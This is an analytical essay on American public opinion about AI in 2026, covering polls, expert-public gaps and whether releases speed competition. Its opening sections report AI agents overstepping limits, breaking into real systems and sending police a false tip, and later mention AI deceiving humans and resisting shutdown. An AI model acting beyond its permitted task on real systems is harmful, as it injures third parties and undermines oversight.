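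In October, Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip through their website for unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called unacceptable.

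Ordinary customers could not have found this out by using ChatGPT or Claude, even though Haiku 4.5 was a public model. They learned about it when the companies chose to publish it.

This episode therefore gives little support to the idea that people learn about AI's risks by using it. As with GPT-4's system card, some of the best evidence came from written reports. But voluntary reports are not a dependable substitute for experience. The Australian government waited about three months for its report, and the public can't tell how many incidents a company has missed or not disclosed.

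The disclosures are strong evidence that the agents of 2026 can break into real systems without anyone intending it, and that their developers may be slow to notice. They are weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, since the agents were mostly pursuing tasks that people had given them and did little known harm. The incidents partly fit OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's prediction that misbehaviour would be discovered while the damage was still modest, although he was thinking of models with hidden goals and Anthropic found recklessness.

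### The calls for a slowdown

In 2023, no leading developer made the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for. By mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the aim as letting government regulation catch up. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

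Some researchers were blunter. One left Anthropic in September over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

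Americans were less suspicious of the warnings than were the critics who accused Anthropic of marketing in the argument over Claude Mythos Preview. In a poll for *Politico*, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, while 26% thought they wanted to make their products seem more powerful or important. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are compatible because people can believe that executives are sincerely frightened without trusting them to address the danger.

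### What the pollsters asked

Most of the polls came within about two weeks of one another, after both the first disclosures and the leaders' warnings, so either could have caused any effect the polls detected. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the most recently published poll in the table, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

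| Poll of US adults | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Main answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico*/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Anadolu Agency |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September; 1,277 | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | Reuters |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |
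| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm | Quinnipiac University Poll |

*Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

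The *Politico* result is hard to turn into a probability, though it sounds the most dramatic, because one person may call a 5% chance of extinction a moderate risk while another may reserve the word for 40%. Even "almost certain" may express strong feeling more than a considered forecast. Before most of the disclosures, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely ranked at least two other issues above AI.

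Support for slowing or pausing AI development also depended heavily on the options pollsters offered, ranging from 48% to 77% of Americans. When *Politico*'s pollsters offered a choice between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because of its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing development would be good or bad, and 55% said good and 13% said bad. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down while another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, a total of 77%.

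None of this shows that a pause had become more popular. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had found slightly more support and less opposition than *Politico*'s pollsters did later, but the questions were worded too differently to conclude that support fell.

### Did opinion move?

Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac had asked some of their questions before, so their results can show change. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, though Reuters presented it as growing wariness.

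Suppose that the August poll also had about 1,277 respondents and that both samples were random. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The three-point rise is 1.6 times that, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of just under one point to a rise of nearly seven. Rounding adds some doubt, because 36% and 39% could conceal a gap of anything from two to four points.

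These figures don't show that opinion stayed still either. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed roughly 4,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise. August was also a poor baseline, because Anthropic had begun disclosing its incidents on 30 July and some respondents may already have heard about them. The comparison mainly measures changes after the leaders' warnings and the later disclosures.

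Quinnipiac's series has a better baseline. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had published its March survey results under the same title, with April 2025 figures for comparison.

| AI in day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and before any company disclosed these break-ins. It then fell by two points between March and September. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the other two rounds were about as precise, the margin for a change between rounds is about 4.7 points. The 11-point rise is far larger than that, but the two-point fall could be sampling error. A true increase of more than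 about three points between March and September is unlikely.

This is decent evidence that the incidents didn't turn many more people against AI in general. But the question concerns day-to-day life, and someone who finds a chatbot useful at work could come to fear rogue agents without changing her answer. Quinnipiac also found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in daily life, at least 7% held both views. In March, Quinnipiac found that 80% were concerned about AI, but that question didn't mention survival, so comparing the two figures can't show whether concern about survival changed.

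People may therefore have become more worried about extinction while their general view of AI stayed the same. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, suggests this, as does YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this outcome rose from 42% of American liberals in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

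That split makes it less likely that people were simply responding to the incidents as evidence. An agent that breaks into a company's computers gives liberals and conservatives the same evidence, so we would expect at least some change among conservatives. Either the two groups heard different accounts, or they trusted different people to interpret them. The comparison also covers three years, so most of the rise among liberals could have happened before anyone knew of the incidents.

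Polls on the speed of AI development don't establish a trend in public opinion. In January, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought so in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The lower September figure probably doesn't mean that the disclosures reassured people. The three pollsters used different samples, and the differences between pollsters could easily account for both changes. The polls do show that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before they heard about the break-ins.

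A better test would repeat identical questions about specific risks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one from February and March and the other from June and July. A third round in the autumn could measure opinion after the disclosures, and the two earlier rounds would show whether concern was already rising. Pollsters would also need to ask what people knew about the incidents. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, but this doesn't show how many understood what the agents had done. Someone could have heard of the incidents and still wrongly believe that an AI deliberately escaped from its makers to attack people.

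### Jobs, data centres and the midterm elections

The 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's series must have another explanation, and worry about jobs is an obvious candidate. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Among people with jobs, the share worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In May, CBS News (2026) found that most Americans, both younger and older, expected AI to reduce jobs. Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed Americans in late June, reports that worry over job loss has appeared throughout its research on AI.

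Other pollsters also found that opinions of AI were worsening before most of the disclosures. In July, Semafor reported on polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten Americans believed AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. In the same research, Gallup (2026) found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

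Polls also covered the data centres that house the computers running AI models. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Among opponents, 72% mentioned electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In a poll of voters early in 2026, 29% named higher electricity bills as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. People can form firm opinions about their electricity bills without knowing anything about AI agents.

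Candidates took up the issue of data centres before the congressional elections on 3 November, so party loyalty may also have influenced the September answers. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap in YouGov's May poll was only nine points. The two polls may differ for other reasons, but Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown since May, and some people's opinions of him probably influenced their answers about AI. Only 31% approved of how he was handling AI, but dissatisfied voters had no obvious alternative, since 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

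Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it every day. Daily use evidently doesn't remove worry, but the British experiment with ChatGPT suggests that daily users might have worried even more if they hadn't used AI every day.

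About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about eight in ten wanted the same for protecting workers, so the results don't show which mattered more. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about AI attacking people, he mentioned the film *The Terminator*. None of the three members of the public quoted in the article mentioned a real incident, but this is only weak evidence about the wider public because reporters choose whom to quote.

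People also worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This answer is consistent with having followed the news, since someone who has learned that agents can break into computers by accident may sensibly conclude that a criminal could make them do it on purpose.

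### What governments did

The clearest response came from Australia, where the government had been the victim. The prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in November that his government was planning tougher rules on AI as a result. Australians learned what the agent had done without using it themselves, but only because it had reached a real government system.

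In the United States, the main policy change came too early to be a response to the disclosures. Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, which RealClearPolling's *American​s See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* describes as a modest increase in oversight. In a Quinnipiac poll taken after the disclosures, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but Trump continued to dismiss warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

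Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill in Congress, and *Politico* published the text on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the incidents companies had disclosed came close to that standard. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would have overridden some state laws.

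In response to the incidents, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August, and the incidents gave it a reason to do so. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission can regulate a model once it is on sale but not the tests in which most of these break-ins happened.

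## Has the public's picture of AI become more accurate?

The polls of autumn 2026 covered only a few weeks. If OpenAI's argument is right, people should come to understand AI better over years, as they gain experience with successive models. Two series of American surveys began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and continued into 2026. They mostly measure feelings about AI, so the evidence on accuracy has to come from one-off tests of knowledge and comparisons with experts.

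### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how Americans have felt each year about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
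| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The share has hardly moved since, although the software tasks that the best models can complete have grown from minutes long to hours long. Perhaps people made up their minds about AI in 2023 and saw no reason to change them. The answer options may also hide a change, because someone who was uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would choose "more concerned" both times.

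Although the total stayed flat, the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, so use has evidently not been enough to reassure them. Concern about jobs is a likely reason, since the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

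The second series comes from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people think about AI and other possible minds. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports on five survey rounds from 2021 to November 2026, each of which put the same questions to a new sample of between 1,099 and 1,344 American adults. Over that period, people became more worried that AI would harm them, other Americans and future generations, and less generous towards AI itself. In 2021, 75% agreed that sentient AIs, meaning AIs able to have feelings and experiences, should be treated with respect, compared with 64% in 2026.

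### How wording changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, November 2026), published on Our World in Data, compares five surveys. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. The table includes two of these surveys, along with one from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026) and a poll by the nonprofit Fathom, described in Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

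| Pollster, 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | Middle | Positive | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | Roser |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm or more good | 55% | Not offered | 34% | Roser |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative or positive impact on the US over ten years | 42% | 32% | 17% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
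| Fathom | Concerned or excited | 23% | 35% | 40% | Axios |

Quinnipiac's negative share is close to Pew's, but its positive share is almost four times as large. Many people who choose a middle option when one is offered may therefore lean positive, though the polls also asked different questions, one about harm and the other about feelings.

Fathom's sample is a likelier explanation for its result than its wording, since its answer options were much like Pew's. Nearly two thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, but in a survey described in Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, only half of adults had used AI in the past week. Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a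 randomly recruited panel the same question.

The trend in Pew's series is a better guide than the level in any one year, but the question's wording changed slightly. In 2021 the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and followed a short definition, so comparisons with that year are a little less reliable than comparisons between later years.

### Tests of what people know

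Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026. When asked which technology first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. This fits Dreksler and colleagues' suspicion about robots and chatbots, but Pew had never asked the question before, so the result can't show whether people's answers have changed.

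Fewer surveys test what people know about AI. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analysed a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research carried out in August 2025.

| Subject of the question | Correct answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| What chatbots do | Write and answer questions with text | 86% |
| How AI learned to write | By reading huge amounts of text | 39% |
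| What a "hallucination" is | AI making something up | 51% |
| What a chatbot does when it answers | Guesses which words should come next | 28% |

The last question had four answer choices, so random guessing would have produced 25% correct. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was that the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% correct. They were also no more likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is.

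This is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether people know what AI can do, because people can judge what a system does without understanding how it works. The database answer is also more reasonable than it looks, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply.

Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up rests on a question that tested whether people knew a technical term. Someone can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the word for it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey that asked 1,503 Americans about the mistakes themselves. It found that 70% thought generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, makes mistakes at least sometimes, and most thought it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. Several of the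 researchers work for Google, which sells such products, but these findings don't make the products look good.

Using AI did not seem to make people more aware of its errors. After adjusting for familiarity and attitudes, Kelley and colleagues found no significant difference between users and non-users in the belief that AI makes mistakes often. Attitudes made a much larger difference, with people who were very or extremely concerned about AI having about 4.5 times the odds of believing this as people who weren't concerned at all. But the adjustment could hide some learning. If using a model convinces people that it is useful and therefore that it rarely errs, comparing users and non-users who find AI equally useful will miss that effect.

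Only one of these surveys tested beliefs about capabilities in any detail. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. The pollsters listed things that AI might do and asked whether it could do them already, would later (and when), or never would. They scored 16 answers from each respondent. Of the respondents, 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between eight and 11, and 15% got seven or fewer.

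If people had guessed by coin toss whether AI could already do each of the 16 things, about 4% would have scored 12 or more, 56% between eight and 11, and 40% seven or fewer. The public did clearly better than this, but most people's scores were in a range that guessing would often produce.

Many people knew that AI can translate correctly and recommend films, but just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and even fewer its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. These last two abilities matter most for the risks MIRI describes, and they are the ones ordinary users are least likely to see.

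People with high scores were also more worried: 79% of them thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of people with low scores. But part of this link comes from the test itself, so it doesn't establish that knowledge leads to concern. The pollsters counted the belief that AI can deceive people as a correct answer, and people who already fear AI are more likely to believe this.

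Beliefs about AI's capabilities are hard to score when the tasks are vague. In a much larger survey in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans how well AI could do 14 kinds of office work. Three quarters thought it was at least as good as humans at research, while 44% thought the same about service and support. "Research" could mean finding a shop's opening hours or designing a clinical trial, so nobody can tell whether those respondents were right.

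None of these tests has an earlier round, so they can't show whether people knew less before ChatGPT. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test of where people encounter AI, a 2023 Pew report in which few Americans could correctly identify AI in everyday situations. Repeating that test would have been more useful than asking people again how much they had heard about AI.

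Old forecasts can also be checked for accuracy. In the Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023), the median respondent expected AI to have "general intelligence" within two years and to reach human level within five. The two-year forecast came due in 2025. That October, AI agents still failed at almost all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the forecast was too early on any demanding definition of general intelligence, though ChatGPT had arguably already met a loose one. The three-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that many respondents had a loose definition in mind.

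### Are some AIs already sentient?

The share of Americans who think that some current AIs are sentient has barely changed through all these releases. It was 18% in 2021, 20% in 2023 and 17% in 2026, according to the Sentience Institute. With samples of this size, the true change between 2021 and 2026 is unlikely to be more than about four points.

Researchers can't mark answers about AI sentience right or wrong because they have no agreed test for it. A model's own words, such as the Bing chatbot's claim to be in love, don't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing can write about feelings whether or not it has any. Bryson Gillette's pollsters said people "recognize" that AI can't experience genuine emotions, which assumes an answer to a question that philosophers and scientists still dispute.

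The AIs that respondents have in mind have also changed, even though the question's wording hasn't. In 2021, a respondent asked about current AIs might have thought of a voice assistant that set kitchen timers. By 2026, a respondent might have spent hours talking to a chatbot about her marriage. The share who call current AIs sentient should have risen if people judged sentience by how human a machine seems, and fallen if using chatbots taught them that these are only programs that predict text. Both effects may have occurred and cancelled out, but a survey that samples different people each time can't show whether they did.

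There is some sign of a temporary change. Between 2021 and 2023, people became more inclined to see AI as having emotions and feelings, but by 2026 this had fallen back to its earlier level. The fall may have happened because AI was no longer new to people. Janet Pauketat, who led the project, suggests instead that people are reacting against the idea of giving AIs moral standing. If so, the fall would reflect what people want to be true as much as anything they learned from the models.

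### The public and the experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors or presenters at 21 conferences.

| Belief or concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
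| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public is therefore much more pessimistic than experts overall, but not about everything. For example, experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers. The two groups agree closely about inaccurate information and bias, which users and journalists have seen for years. They disagree most about the effect AI will eventually have on the country as a whole.

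Brauner and colleagues compared the views of 1,100 Germans with those of 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments over the next ten years, such as AI creating many jobs or seeing humans as a threat. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating for risk was 19 among the academics and 35 among the public. The average rating for benefit was 15 among the academics and −5 among the public.

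The public and the academics largely agreed about which developments were likelier than others, with a correlation of 0.73. But the public rated it more likely than the academics did that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it. Some of this difference may be exaggerated fear, and some may come from unsure people choosing ratings near the middle of the scale. Such people would rate developments higher than experts who consider them very unlikely, and lower than experts who consider them very likely. Consistent with this, the public's ratings were bunched more closely together, and the public rated some hopeful developments, including better health, as less likely than the academics did.

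In the same study, when judging whether a development would be good overall, the academics weighed its benefits about three times as heavily as its risks, and the public weighed them about twice as heavily. Part of their disagreement about whether to welcome AI may therefore reflect different values rather than mistakes about what it will do.

Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of accuracy for other reasons too. Experts disagree with one another, so their average depends on who answers. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. These figures imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. In the German study, fewer than half of the academics described themselves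 as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest said they were only well informed or had basic knowledge.

Experts also have something to gain. Three quarters of those in Pew Research Center's survey expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but only 39% of those employed by companies did. This difference doesn't show which group is biased. Company employees may know about safety work that academics can't see, or they may find it uncomfortable to distrust their employers. People who expect AI to be a disaster may also avoid careers in it, which would make the field more optimistic than the evidence warrants.

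Specialists have forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions who need not be experts in the subject. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two groups on 38 questions from 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, whose answers were known by mid-2025. The result supports listening to both groups, but it doesn't show that either can predict AI's effects over 20 years. The institute's panel of AI experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*, expects AI to have major effects on society by 2040, but its members disagree widely about how fast those effects will come.

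Public opinion about AI's effect on jobs has moved further from what experts thought in 2024. That year, 64% of Americans and 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. By June 2026, the share of Americans had risen to 71%. If the experts were right, the public has become less accurate. But the experts may also have changed their minds after two years of new models, and employment figures will eventually be better evidence than either group's opinion.

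### Paying users, free users and non-users

Even if releases teach people about AI, those people can't all be learning from the same model. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in July, of whom just over 50 million (roughly 6%) paid. New England Public Media (2026) cites bank data showing that about 3% of American households were paying for any AI service in February. Other people have subscriptions paid for by their employers or universities. In a survey described in Imagining the Digital Future's *Close Encounters of the AI Kind*, 20% of people who used language models had a paid subscription, but only 4% paid for it themselves.

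Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, sees a growing gap in people's understanding of AI. He thinks many people tried the free version of ChatGPT once and let that define their opinion (Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026)). Free products can also be older than they appear. In April 2026, Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model whose knowledge ended in April 2024, although people might assume that the AI they can speak with is the smartest one. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in two years. People who judge AI by the voice mode's mistakes may be judging it by a system that far behind the best model.

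Karpathy's claim is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. No known published survey has given paying users, free users and non-users the same test of what AI can do. The nearest substitutes are surveys that compare people by how often they use AI, and these don't clearly show that users know more. Regular users did no better than others on Searchlight's question about how chatbots answer. In Bryson Gillette's poll, high scorers used AI about as much as adults in general, although low scorers were more likely never to have used it. Daily users and low scorers supported unrestricted development of advanced AI at the same rate, 39%.

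Heavy users worry less about AI. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They were less worried than the general public about every harm on Anthropic's list, but just as keen on government involvement in AI. Nearly two thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably explains the difference in worry.

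A simple comparison of paying and free users wouldn't settle the question either. People whose employers pay for AI are far more likely to use it for work, as Epoch AI found, so they see it do different things. Paying may also change what people notice. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave some participants a weak model with a flattering description of its abilities, and some a strong model with a modest description. Participants' ratings followed the description more closely than the model's actual performance. A subscriber who has read that she is getting the most intelligent model available may therefore rate it highly even if it performs poorly.

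A better study would give randomly chosen free users a subscription for a month, without telling them how good the model was supposed to be, and then test what they believed AI could do. If they scored much higher than people who kept the free version, Karpathy would be right, and releasing a strong model only to subscribers would leave most of the public poorly informed about it. Someone who knows only an old chatbot may worry too much about faults that newer models no longer have, and too little about an agent's ability to break into a hospital's computers. Developers could narrow the gap by giving everyone a few free hours a month with their best public model, though they would need enough computing capacity to serve hundreds of millions of people.

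## Do public releases speed up AI development?

When a developer gives the public a few free hours with its best model, its competitors get them too. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would change its plans significantly if its releases sped up an unsafe race. If a release speeds up AI development, people have less time to act on what they have learned. Even if the public learned a good deal about AI from a release, society could easily end up worse prepared if the release also brought dangerous systems a year closer.

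### How a release can help rivals

A release speeds up rivals most simply by proving that people want the product. Business Standard reported that ChatGPT gained its first million users in less than a week, which OpenAI's competitors could not have predicted from any internal test. Such demand gives investors a reason to fund larger models and other companies a reason to launch their own products before customers settle on a competitor's.

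Rivals can also learn from the model itself. A company can ask a public chatbot many thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs much less than paying people to write them. If the developer lets people download the model, as DeepSeek did with R1, rivals can modify it directly.

It is hard to tell how much this copying contributes. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best downloadable models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Copying may help keep the gap that short, but the companies that make downloadable models also do their own research.

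Researchers can also use a public model to build the next one. Claude Fable 5 roughly halved the time people needed in METR's research pilot, and engineers at a rival company could get similar help for the price of a subscription. This can't have mattered much in 2022, when ChatGPT was bad at programming, but it may now be one of the most important ways that public releases speed up AI development.

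Some of these routes don't require a public release. Investors can see a model in private, and two students recreated GPT-2 before OpenAI published the full version.

### What Google and Microsoft did

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved numerous groups onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, which is based on a *New York Times* report. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google wanted generative AI in every service with more than a billion users within months. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out (Fortune, 2023).

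Bard's first video demonstration contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell sharply. At a staff meeting a few weeks later, one employee said that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", according to Fortune (2023), but Pichai disagreed.

Microsoft announced Bing's chatbot the day after Google announced Bard. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

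The timing suggests that ChatGPT's launch did not cause Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) came out on 21 October, almost six weeks before the launch. In January, Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had been discussing the deal for months and that documents sent to investors had given the end of 2022 as the target for closing it.

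ChatGPT may still have improved the terms for OpenAI. A 2021 share sale implied that the company was worth nearly $20 billion, and the January reports put its value at $29 billion. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* called the $29 billion figure a big valuation for a company that hadn't worked out its business model. But Microsoft had been using GPT-4 since late summer 2022, so it already knew more about OpenAI's technology than anyone could learn from ChatGPT. Private access probably mattered more to Microsoft than the public release.

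### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out, but didn't launch it until March 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2026 podcast interview that the company waited because it feared starting an arms race, NDTV reported. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

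*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an example of a costly signal, a statement or action that hurts the sender if it breaks its word. A promise to be careful is weak evidence of good intentions because a reckless company can make the same promise without giving anything up. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by holding Claude back until another company had released a similar product, and a reckless company would be less willing to do that.

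The paper contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. It also described GPT-4's system card as a less successful signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly tried to remove her over the criticism.

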